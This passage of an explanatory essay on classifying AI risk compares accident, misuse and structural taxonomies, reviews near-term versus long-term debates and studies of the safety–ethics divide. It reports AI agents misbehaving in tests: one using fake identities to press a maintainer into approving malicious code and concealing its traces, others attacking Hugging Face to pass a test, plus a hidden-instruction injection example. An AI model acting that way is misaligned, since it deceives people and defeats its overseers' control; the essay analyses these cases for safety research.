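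The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes wanted to keep the distinction because he needed a short way to say that the people who switched on an AI system did not want the harm it caused. When he says that AI might kill everyone, newcomers tend to assume that somebody would use it for that purpose, even after he has corrected them many times. He also noted that the presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant that partly melted down in 1979, had "accident" in its name and still assigned plenty of blame. Another commenter replied that road safety specialists are giving up the word because they think it excuses drivers.

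Defining an accident as unintended harm settles this part of the dispute, because it leaves open whether anybody was negligent. Krueger later added that he objected more to treating "accident" and "misuse" as the only options than to the words themselves, and Byrnes agreed that there are others. Byrnes imagined two countries at war, each with a very capable AI system that does what its generals ask, and humanity dying in the crossfire. Neither system malfunctioned and neither side was necessarily a bad actor, so neither word fits the deaths.

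Rob Bensinger of MIRI raised a case that seems to fit both categories. Someone builds an AI system to make himself dictator, but he fails to align it and it escapes his control. Bensinger would call this an accident, because the builder's wishes make no difference if he can't get the system to carry them out. This classification makes sense for an engineer, since the same system would have caused the same disaster under an owner with better intentions, but it makes less sense for the police, who could have prevented the disaster by arresting the builder.

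### Negligence

Sebastian Farquhar, a colleague of Shah's, took Krueger to be describing catastrophes that nobody intends but that negligence makes possible. He placed these between accidents and misuse. Lawyers have long distinguished several degrees of fault in this middle ground. Suppose a company sells an agent that tidies hospital records, and the agent deletes some patients' allergy notes. American criminal law would commonly use terms like these:

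| What the company did | Degree of fault |
|---|---|
| Tested the agent properly and found no problem | None |
| Skipped tests that a careful company would have run | Negligence |
| Saw in tests that the agent might delete notes, and sold it anyway | Recklessness |
| Was practically certain that the agent would delete notes, and accepted this | Knowledge |
| Wanted the agent to delete notes | Purpose |

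The patients suffer the same harm in every row. Almost everyone would call the first case an accident and the last one misuse. Krueger is worried about the three in between. It can be hard to say which row a large organisation belongs in. At OpenAI, for example, one team had information about the agents, but the company's leaders did not act on it.

### Classifications based on cause

Many researchers have tried to find better terms than "accidents" and "misuse". For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected 65 classifications of AI risk and extracted 1,612 risks from them. For each risk, they recorded whether the source attributed it to people or to an AI system, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. An updated version, *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), has 1,725 risks from 74 classifications.

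In the 1,612-risk edition, sources attributed 41% of the risks to AI systems and 39% to people. They presented 34% as intentional and 35% as unintentional, and didn't clearly specify the intent behind the other 31%. They placed 62% after deployment and only 13% before it. The newsletter *1,725 Ways AI Could Go Wrong* gives similar shares for the current edition, with 35% intentional and 37% unintentional. These percentages count entries in lists, so a risk that ten researchers mention can count ten times, and they don't measure how likely or severe any of the risks are. They therefore don't support the newsletter's conclusion that most of the danger is harm nobody set out to cause.

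Slattery and colleagues define an intentional risk as one that results from an "expected outcome from pursuing a goal". Under that definition, a company that expects its product to hurt some customers and sells it anyway causes the harm intentionally, even if it would rather nobody got hurt. In practice, they coded each risk as its source presented it, so their database mixes many people's ideas of intent.

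Real incidents differ from the risks in these lists. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* applies the same labels to the AI Incident Database and classes 51% of the reported incidents as intentional. Deepfake video was the most common purpose of the systems involved. The difference may be partly because victims report fraud more often than subtler harms. Only 2% of the incidents happened before deployment, but that figure could be falsely reassuring, since OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all had their serious incidents of 2026 during tests.

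Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify harms to whole societies by who is accountable. They ask up to five questions about the people who created the AI technology:

1. Is one identifiable group mainly accountable for it? If not, the harm comes from diffusion of responsibility.
2. Did its creators expect it to have a major effect on society? If not, the effect was "bigger than expected".
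3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk? If not, the effect was "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend to harm anyone? If not, they showed wilful indifference.
5. Were they acting mainly for a state? If so, this is state weaponisation, and otherwise it is criminal weaponisation.

Safety engineers use similar trees to make sure they have covered every way a machine can fail. Critch and Russell admit that covering every case is not enough. For example, sorting risks by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover every case but would not be useful.

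Their tree is more useful than that because it has a place for the cases that Krueger and Byrnes raised. Harm that developers foresee and accept falls under wilful indifference. *TASRA* illustrates this with an invented company that learns from automated testing that it can gain users by getting them to cause each other problems that only its products solve. Some employees complain, but the company never finds a convenient time to change its profitable strategy. Diffusion of responsibility covers harms that no single actor causes. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs from many firms interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off American share prices within minutes, though people could reverse the damage.

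### Classifications based on remedy

Other researchers group risks by what might prevent them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AIs. The last two categories divide up what many people would call accidents. Audits, better security and a stronger safety culture can help prevent a laboratory's staff from letting a dangerous model leak, but even a careful laboratory needs research on how to control a model that deceives its makers. For races, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend regulation and international coordination, and for malicious use they recommend stronger biosecurity and restricted access to the most dangerous models.

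Two years after the exchange with Krueger, Shah led a similar effort at Google DeepMind. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) group risks partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse the user has bad intent, and in misalignment the AI system does, knowingly causing harm that its developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system causes harm without realising it. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance. Shah and colleagues define structural risk much as Zwetsloot and Dafoe do.

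Shah and colleagues warn that these groups overlap and do not cover everything. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help smuggle a copy of itself out of the company, which would be both misalignment and misuse. Their definition of misuse also leaves a gap, because it requires the user to act against the developer's intent. An AI company's chief executive who used its models to stage a coup would not clearly qualify, because he would be the developer.

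The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 experts, uses only three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It counts loss of control as a malfunction, along with invented facts and faulty computer code. "Systemic", which is easily confused with "structural", refers here to the effects of widespread use, such as lost jobs and weaker critical thinking. The report treats competition between developers as an obstacle to managing these risks rather than as one of them. The European Union's AI Act instead uses "systemic" for large-scale harm from general-purpose models. An epidemic that terrorists engineered with a chatbot's help could therefore be a systemic risk in European law and malicious use in the international report.

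### AISI's agents and the maintainer

An incident that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed in August 2026 is a hard test for all of these classifications. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions that AI models took on the live internet. They occurred in ten of the institute's 122 runs with open internet access and the developers' filters off. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

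In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code. The agent also sent harmful files to real people and left messages inviting other agents to work with it. Later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

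AISI discovered this on 28 July, when its security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It stopped the tests within about an hour and has found no resulting harm. In several cases, though, the attack failed because people were alert, and no technical barrier would have stopped it.

Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone or forbidden it to do so. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear unsolvable within the rules. In others, the agent misbehaved despite having the instructions it needed. AISI also admits it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. So far, the account comes largely from AISI itself. It wants METR to conduct an independent review, and it declined interview requests from Scientific American.

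### Four cases, five classifications

The table applies each classification's definitions to this incident and three others. Uber's engineers turned off an emergency brake before a test car killed a pedestrian. State-sponsored hackers used Claude to break into companies and government agencies. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to pass a test.

| Classification | Uber crash (2018) | Espionage campaign (2025) | Hugging Face (2026) | AISI tests (2026) |
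|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues | Human or AI; unintentional; timing unclear | Human; intentional; after deployment | AI; intent unclear; before deployment | AI; intent unclear; timing unclear |
| Critch and Russell | Wilful indifference or worse than expected | State weaponisation or wilful indifference | Bigger than expected | Bigger than expected |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Organisational risk and AI race | Malicious use | Rogue AI and organisational risk | Rogue AI and organisational risk |
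| Shah and colleagues | Mistake | Misuse | Misalignment | Misalignment or mistake |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malfunction | Malicious use | Malfunction | Malfunction |

Some of these placements stretch the definitions. Critch and Russell wrote about harm to whole societies, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote about catastrophes, and the international report covers general-purpose AI, so a crash that killed one person is outside their intended scope.

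The espionage campaign is the easiest case to classify, because people chose the targets and wanted the break-ins. It is difficult only for Critch and Russell's decision tree, which classifies harms through questions about a technology's creators. If the hackers count as the creators, because they built their own attack software around Claude, the campaign is state weaponisation. If Anthropic counts as the creator, it is wilful indifference, because Anthropic anticipated misuse but did not intend it. That seems unfair to a company that had trained Claude to refuse harmful requests, but the tree has no question about whether the creators took precautions.

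The Uber crash shows how much a classification can leave out. "Mistake" and "malfunction" correctly describe software that failed to recognise a pedestrian, but they don't cover the engineers' switching off the brake or the pressure they felt from competitors. Only Hendrycks and colleagues have categories for both.

Under Shah and colleagues' definitions, whether the behaviour in the AISI tests was misalignment or a mistake depends on what Mythos 5 knew. It was misalignment if the agent knew that the maintainer was a real person. If the agent thought everything was part of a simulation, its behaviour looks more like a mistake, although Shah and colleagues define a mistake as a short sequence of outputs and the agent kept going for a long time. AISI cannot yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real, and its evidence so far is mixed.

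### Whose intent, and intent to do what?

When an AI system plans a harmful act, "intentional" can mean that the act is a deliberate step in the plan, that the system knows what the act will do to people, or that it wants to hurt them as an end in itself. Suppose a police cadet on a training exercise kicks down the door of a real family's house, thinking it's part of the exercise. She meant to kick the door down, but she didn't know she was frightening anyone and didn't want to.

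Mythos 5's deception was intentional in the first sense, because the agent chose steps towards a goal and changed them when they failed. One can observe this without deciding whether an AI system has a mind. It is uncertain whether the deception was intentional in the second sense. AISI's account gives no sign that it was intentional in the third, since the agent was trying to solve the challenge.

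Whether a harm counts as an accident or misuse also depends on whose intent is considered. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) classifies harm by the intent of the operator, the person who deploys the agent. In one of its examples, an agent visits a web page containing a hidden instruction and starts sending data to an attacker. The paper counts this as unintentional because the operator meant no harm, but judged by the attacker's intent, it is misuse.

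Ordinary people's judgements of blame shift with how much the AI system decides for itself. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave British and American volunteers a story in which an AI system takes money by hacking bank accounts. They varied what the user had asked for, and about 50 people read each version. The volunteers rated how much the user and the AI were to blame, from 0 to 100.

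| What the user chose | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The goal (make money) and the method (hack banks) | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| Only the goal | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Neither | 49.4 | 73.2 |

In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, volunteers shifted much of the blame from the user to the AI when the AI chose the method, but letting it choose the goal as well made almost no further difference. When the roles were swapped, so that the AI gave the instruction and the person did the hacking, volunteers consistently judged the person to be more of a cause, even for the same act. When the scenario also mentioned the developer, they saw the developer as a major cause and the user as less of one, but held the AI as responsible as before.

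These are reactions to a short invented story in which everyone's part is clear, whereas in real cases people dispute who did what. The results still matter because courts often rely on common sense to decide who caused a harm. They also suggest a risk for victims, since a jury might put most of the blame on the AI, the only party in the story that cannot pay compensation.

### Remedies, liability and teams

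If a badly designed test was the main cause of AISI's incident, the remedy is a better test. AISI is limiting internet access, adding monitoring that can block an agent while it works, and checking that agents can solve each task in the intended way. These changes don't make Mythos 5 less willing to deceive people, so if misalignment was the main cause, Anthropic also needs to change how it trains the model.

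Some safeguards help whether a harm is classed as an accident or as misuse. Limited access and close monitoring, which Shah and colleagues also recommend, would restrain an agent that has bad goals or misunderstands its situation, and to some extent one that is working for a criminal.

Training is different, because making a model better aligned can make it easier to misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think alignment doesn't have to. A developer who treats every incident as misalignment might therefore reduce the risk of misalignment but increase the risk of misuse.

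Liability is easiest to assign when a person orders the harm, and harder when the user asked for something lawful but the AI agent chose an illegal way to do it. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper, argues that a general request does not establish the user's direct liability, because the agent's decisions obscure the link between the request and the harm. It mentions the law on animals, under which a victim sues the owner or keeper because an animal cannot be a defendant.

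It isn't obvious who the keeper of an AI agent is. Anthropic trained Mythos 5, but AISI connected it to the internet and ran it without its filters. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that when agents from several companies act together, it may be impossible to trace responsibility to a single party. Responsibility was easier to trace in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI ran all the agents. If developers were liable for damage whatever the cause, it would matter less whether the damage was called an accident or misuse. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest developer liability even for malicious use, but developers would then pay for crimes they may have tried hard to prevent.

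Inside a company, the label can also determine who works on the problem. Misuse teams ban accounts and block requests, while alignment researchers change how a model learns. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes and structural risks out of their technical plan. They expect ordinary testing to make severe mistakes unlikely, and they think structural risks usually require new norms or institutions that a developer cannot create alone. Both reasons are sensible, but an incident like the Uber crash, which combined a software mistake with competitive pressure, would fall outside the plan.

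A more accusing word than "accident" would not necessarily help. In the exchange with Krueger, someone proposed "recklessness" instead, and Bensinger replied that researchers who don't feel reckless would conclude that the warning was meant for others. AISI is analysing its own incident as both a security problem and an alignment problem, and is searching its past tests for similar behaviour that nobody noticed.

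## Do near-term and long-term concerns compete?

People also sort AI's harms by when they expect them. Near-term harms come from systems that exist already or soon will, and long-term harms come from more capable systems that may follow. It is tempting to match these periods with causes, so that careless software belongs to the present and rogue machines to the future. But each cause has examples in both periods:

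| Cause | Near-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | A self-driving car hits a pedestrian whom its software did not recognise | A system far more capable than people pursues a badly specified goal and resists being switched off |
| Misuse | Propagandists fill social media with faked news reports before an election | Terrorists use AI to design a virus deadlier and more infectious than any natural one |
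| Structure | Shops track their customers ever more closely because their competitors do | Companies and governments replace people with AI until most people have little influence |

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) notes that extinction scenarios involving misaligned AI usually assume a system at least as capable as people, but those involving accidents or misuse need not. It cites a 2022 study that found a system built to design medicines could easily be made to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. Someone would still have to make and spread the chemicals, but the software already existed.

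### Four questions behind two words

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that people who say "near-term" or "long-term" are often answering several questions at once:

1. Capabilities: do they care about current AI systems or much more advanced ones?
2. Impacts: do they care about effects on society now or far in the future?
3. Certainty: do they want to work on well-understood problems or more speculative ones?
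4. Extremity: do they care about harms of every size or mainly the largest?

Each question has a range of possible answers, and a near-term answer to one can go with a long-term answer to another. Suppose banks use today's software to decide on loans, and it unfairly rejects people from poor districts. The rejections are easy to document, but their effect on who owns a home could last for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone feared that researchers would neglect such lasting effects because these belong to neither camp, and focused their own work on them.

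Vague terms have also led people to argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni used a survey to argue that superhuman AI was not a threat, since experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think that Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem already. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had expressed the doubt about feasibility by comparing worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

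Some disagreements are moral, so no forecast will settle them. Someone who thinks society should help its worst-off members first may choose to work on AI and inequality whatever she believes about superintelligence.

### Sudden and accumulating catastrophe

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions whether existential risk is a distant concern at all. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" catastrophes. In a decisive catastrophe, a very advanced system such as the paper-clip maker causes disaster at a particular moment. In an accumulative one, smaller harms weaken a society's economy and politics until some shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kulveit and colleagues, who describe a similarly slow loss of human influence, quote her comparison with a frog in gradually heating water.

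Suppose that faked videos have destroyed trust in news and official announcements, that automated fraud has weakened the banks, and that hackers then shut down the power grid. A healthy society might survive any one of these, but together they could be much worse because people would not believe emergency instructions and could not buy supplies. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) likewise argues that harms from existing systems could worsen other existential risks, though it describes itself as a first step and leaves estimates of the likelihood to later work. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses Kasirzadeh's contrast to argue that debates about AI safety consider too few ways a catastrophe could happen.

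If present harms can accumulate into a catastrophe, some work on them also helps prevent extinction. But Kasirzadeh's scenario shows only how harms could compound, and whether they will depends partly on how quickly societies repair the damage between shocks. Even if she is right, some present harms would add far more to the risk of catastrophe than others. Protecting the power grid would do much more to prevent a collapse than better rules on face recognition, although the rules might be just as urgent for people at risk of wrongful arrest.

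According to a broader argument, which Swoboda and colleagues call the argument from human frailty, AI can cause a catastrophe only through ordinary human failings, such as carelessness, malice or belief in hype. On this view, society already has good reasons to correct those failings, and doing so would also deal with the extreme risks, making separate work on extinction largely unnecessary.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that correcting human failings would prevent many serious harms, but they doubt that it is enough. Nobody can tell which failings matter most without studying how a catastrophe might happen. People may also be unable to overcome their failings in time. And if every bad outcome counts as a human failing, the advice to correct human failings is true but doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

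### Does talk of extinction distract the public?

Many critics make the stronger claim that attention to extinction draws attention away from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A British House of Lords committee said that exaggerated fears about human survival must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

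Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim on the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. Two experiments used only Americans, and the other was half American and half British. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about immediate harms, and a third read about benefits. A control group read none. To keep the writing consistent, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

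Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be. If talk of extinction distracts people, those who read about it should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did. The table shows how much their ratings of immediate harms differed:

| Experiment | What people rated | Scale | Difference from control group | Adjusted p-value |
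|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (3,000 people) | Capability | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| 2 (3,000 people) | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 2 | Impact | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 3 (4,800 people) | Capability | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Capability | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 3 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| 3 | Impact | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is roughly how often chance alone would produce so large a difference, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. The figures here include a correction for testing many hypotheses at once. Only the drop in perceived impact in the second experiment suggests distraction. It narrowly misses the 0.05 threshold, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The clearest result, from the first experiment, is the opposite of distraction, because reading about extinction made people think AI more capable of immediate harm. Hoes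 and Gilardi later decided that their question about capability mixed up likelihood and impact, so this result is hard to interpret.

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but participants remained more concerned about immediate harms. This is good evidence that a person can become more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about bias or lost jobs.

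The experiments are much weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments. Participants could call both kinds of risk serious, but an editor with room for one story about AI has to choose. The control group read no headlines, so the experiments did not measure what happens when a story about extinction replaces one about wrongful arrests. They also did not measure the effect of reading such stories for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

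### Laws and money

Some critics say that warnings of extinction attract investment in AI by making it sound powerful. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT better explains the rise. Critics also say that companies use distant dangers to avoid discussing present ones. Swoboda and colleagues reply that companies do care about present harms that damage their brands. Google, for example, withdrew an image generator for further testing after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures.

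They also found that politicians were still addressing present harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several laws on deepfakes and other faked content but vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses.

These examples make it hard to argue that concern about extinction has taken over lawmaking, but they don't show what legislators would have done if nobody had raised it. Swoboda and colleagues admit that the Bletchley summit emphasised existential risk, which they consider natural for an international meeting, and that some distraction is possible. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned about such risks. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, cited in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, take the opposite view, that influential plans for governing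 AI make documented harms less visible.

Public attention is also a poor guide to budgets. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a forum post on the field's funding, found that money and researchers' attention rarely arrive together. Whether AI safety takes money from AI ethics depends on where that money would otherwise have gone. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* notes that effective altruists, who supply much of the field's philanthropy, began largely with causes such as malaria nets and deworming. A grant for extinction-risk research may therefore have taken more money from global health than from AI ethics.

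Near-term and long-term concerns are more likely to compete directly when a government or company sets aside a fixed sum for reducing AI's harms. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that government funding for AI safety overtook philanthropic funding around 2023. If that is right, more of the field's money now comes from budgets that officials could have spent on present harms instead.

### Do the two communities work together?

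Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly write papers with others in their own community. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Among people who had written at least two of the selected papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one community.

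Their figures imply that out of 1,000 collaborations, 469 were between two safety researchers, 362 were between two ethics researchers, and 169 were between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. If people had chosen partners without regard to community, about half of the collaborations would have been mixed.

The divide is probably less sharp than that. Roytburg and Miller classify 51% of these researchers as "mixed" because their papers use terms from both fields. But the percentages they report for each community and for the whole network are exactly consistent if one leaves out the mixed group or assigns its members to a side. They also label researchers by their papers, so co-authors, who share at least one paper, will tend to have the same label.

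Roytburg and Miller present the links between the safety and ethics communities as fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the community labels at random, so most of this concentration would exist in any network with a few very prolific authors. They found better evidence of separation in the share of safety–ethics pairs that could be connected in five steps from co-author to co-author, which was 16.9%, against 21.5% with random labels.

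Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied what papers say rather than who wrote them. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety, including work that laboratories had published on their own websites. A language model scored how seriously each paper discussed the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. These scores sorted all but 19 papers, whose full text was unavailable, into four groups:

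| How the paper treats the other field | Papers | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement: hardly discusses it | 3,373 | 95.4 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence: sets both fields' concerns side by side | 72 | 2.0 |
| Critical bridging: discusses disagreements and looks for joint work | 59 | 1.7 |
| Radical confrontation: tries to discredit it | 32 | 0.9 |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but their scores can't show whether an omission was deliberate. A paper on how to find a particular feature inside a neural network may have no reason to mention hiring discrimination. The labels are also uncertain, because the researchers at first agreed only modestly with the model. Agreement improved after they read the model's explanations, which may have swayed them.

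Open hostility is rare in these papers. In AI ethics, 1.48% of papers were confrontational, compared with 0.34% in AI safety. The study left out social media and the main AI safety forums, where people may be less polite.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that the two communities work on "bridging problems", research problems that matter to both, without needing to merge or agree on values. For example, researchers in both fields doubt whether standard tests measure what they claim to. An ethics researcher might ask whether a test predicts how a chatbot affects its users, and a safety researcher might ask whether a model that scores well will also perform well in unfamiliar conditions. They could design a better test together. Other shared problems include making a model's decisions understandable and deciding who should have access to powerful models.

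Part of the separation comes from how AI safety grew. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk formed a single community with its own ways of producing knowledge. They studied its web forums and careers advice, its forecasting, its research papers and its prize competitions. The paper opens with an imaginary student who wants to understand the ethical consequences of AI. She joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models at a technology company, and keeps up with safety research on the community's forums.

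Her story suggests how the two fields could compete for people even if the public isn't distracted. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, only a few dozen people worked full-time on the risks of advanced AI in 2017, and much of the field's growth since then came from active recruitment. Some of those recruits might otherwise have gone into AI ethics, but others might have worked in unrelated areas such as online advertising. Ahmed and colleagues did not count either group. They also studied only the safety community, so their work can't show whether AI ethics is equally closed.

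### Human preferences: one technique for both concerns

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that perhaps the most striking overlap between the fields is the effort to learn people's values and preferences. In one common technique, a chatbot writes two answers and a person picks the better one. A second model learns from many such choices to score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Training then adjusts the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers. Developers can use this to teach a quality such as politeness, which nobody can define in a formula.

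Suppose 100 people compare two answers to a question about a rejected welfare claim. Answer A is short and polished, while Answer B explains how to appeal.

| Raters | Prefer A | Prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| 80 who have never claimed welfare | 60 | 20 |
| 20 who have | 2 | 18 |
| All 100 | 62 | 38 |

The chatbot learns to write answers like A, even though nine in ten people who know the system prefer B. An AI ethics researcher would object that the majority has outvoted the people affected. A researcher worried about loss of control would notice that most raters could not tell which answer was more useful. That problem will get worse if AI systems take on work that hardly anyone can check.

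Both researchers would want the developer to record who gave each rating and what that person knew about the subject. The developer could then give more weight to ratings from people with experience of welfare claims. It could also use the records to find other topics on which most raters are guessing, such as computer security, where a plausible answer might contain a dangerous flaw.

Even with better records, people can still disagree about whose preferences should count. The fields cooperate most directly on learning or modelling what people want, but they also argue about it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that about 25% of bridging papers and 38% of confrontational ones dealt with this topic, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. Some of the confrontational papers question whether a developer can combine conflicting values into a single target.

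Safeguards can also interfere with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing abusive language had biased models against marginalised groups. This could happen if, for example, a filter removes posts in which people describe the insults they receive, leaving the model with fewer examples of how those people write. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend studying such conflicts systematically, including who is harmed.

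### A budget that cannot serve both

Near-term and long-term safety work can share techniques more easily than working hours. Suppose a developer has $1 million for human reviewers at $50 an hour, which buys 20,000 hours. Hours they spend removing stereotypes and abuse from the training data aren't available for reading records of agents' test runs to look for attempts to get round restrictions.

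Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge such a trade-off. They note that some views of current risk favour removing bias and toxicity from training data, but that this might be ineffective under some views of existential risk. An agent trained on perfectly clean data could still learn that breaking into another computer earns a high score.

Someone who cares about both harms will usually want to divide the hours, because the easiest problems to find come first. Suppose the first 5,000 hours on either task would prevent half of the harm it addresses, and each further 5,000 hours would prevent half of what remained:

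| Hours on training data | Hours on agent records | Bias harm prevented (%) | Agent harm prevented (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0 | 94 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 75 | 75 |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 50 | 88 |
| 0 | 20,000 | 0 | 94 |

Moving the last 5,000 hours from training data to agent records would prevent about six percentage points more of the harm from agents but 50 points less of the harm from bias. That makes sense only if the harm from agents is at least eight times as large as the harm from bias. Many people who fear extinction think it is far larger than that, so they would spend the whole budget on agents. They compete for this budget with people who worry about bias. But both groups would gain if the developer had to spend $2 million, so they have a reason to support the same regulation.

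### When forecasts get shorter

A harm can move from long-term to near-term only because forecasts change. Prunkl and Whittlestone point out that preparing for advanced AI looks much more urgent to someone who expects very fast progress within a few years. Suppose this person gives a harm 5% less weight for each year it lies ahead. A catastrophe 50 years away then gets about 8% of its full weight, and one ten years away gets about 60%. If their forecast changes from 50 years to ten, the risk becomes nearly eight times as important to them, even though they expect the same catastrophe with the same probability.

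Recent warnings give earlier dates. Hubinger's estimate of extinction covers the next ten years, and Coxon spoke of the end of this decade. If those dates are right, the potential victims include most people now alive.

The boundary between near-term and long-term concerns has also shifted. When Prunkl and Whittlestone wrote in 2020, their examples of near-term concerns included biased algorithms, privacy, self-driving car accidents and autonomous weapons. An incident like the Hugging Face attack would have seemed much more distant then, but it now counts as a near-term accident. Ng's comparison with Mars has weakened too, because researchers can now study agents that get round restrictions.

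However, a harm does not become more certain because it is forecast to come sooner. Extinction by 2030 is still a prediction, so people who prioritize present harms because they have already happened need not change their minds. If the prediction proves wrong, people harmed in the meantime will have lost any resources diverted from them.

A belief that time is short may also drive the two communities further apart. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel there is no time to write papers. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish work. But publishing through conferences and journals exposes research to people outside the researcher's circle. Building trust with affected communities and passing laws can take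 years, and someone who expects the decisive period to end before then will be tempted to skip both.

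## Should the field be defined widely or narrowly?

Some philosophers think the split between AI safety and AI ethics rests on a bad definition. In *What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or use of AI systems. On this definition, someone who looks for bias in hiring software works in the same field as someone who studies how to control a superintelligent system.

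Few people in AI safety would reject that as a slogan, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini complain that many who accept it in words apply a narrower idea in practice. For instance, a foundation might announce that it wants to make AI safe for everyone and then turn down every proposal about privacy. They think this matters because a field's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with and which experts a government consults.

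### Two purposes and two rivals

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask what "AI safety" should mean, an approach philosophers call conceptual engineering. They judge a definition by whether it explains why the standard topics of AI safety research belong together and whether using it would help to reduce harm from AI.

"What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?" compares its definition of the field with two rivals. The "Catastrophic Conception" limits AI safety only or mainly to catastrophes caused by future systems. The "Engineering Conception" treats it as a branch of safety engineering, so a project counts only if it uses engineers' methods.

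Neither rival definition fits the field's standard topics well. Defining the field by the size of the harm fits poorly because most technical research consists of experiments on existing models, and the techniques usually apply to harms of any size. For example, a language model can produce both racial abuse and instructions for a bomb because its training text contained both. The engineering definition leaves out philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would tend to seek power, as well as proposals to license very large training runs, though both are central to the field.

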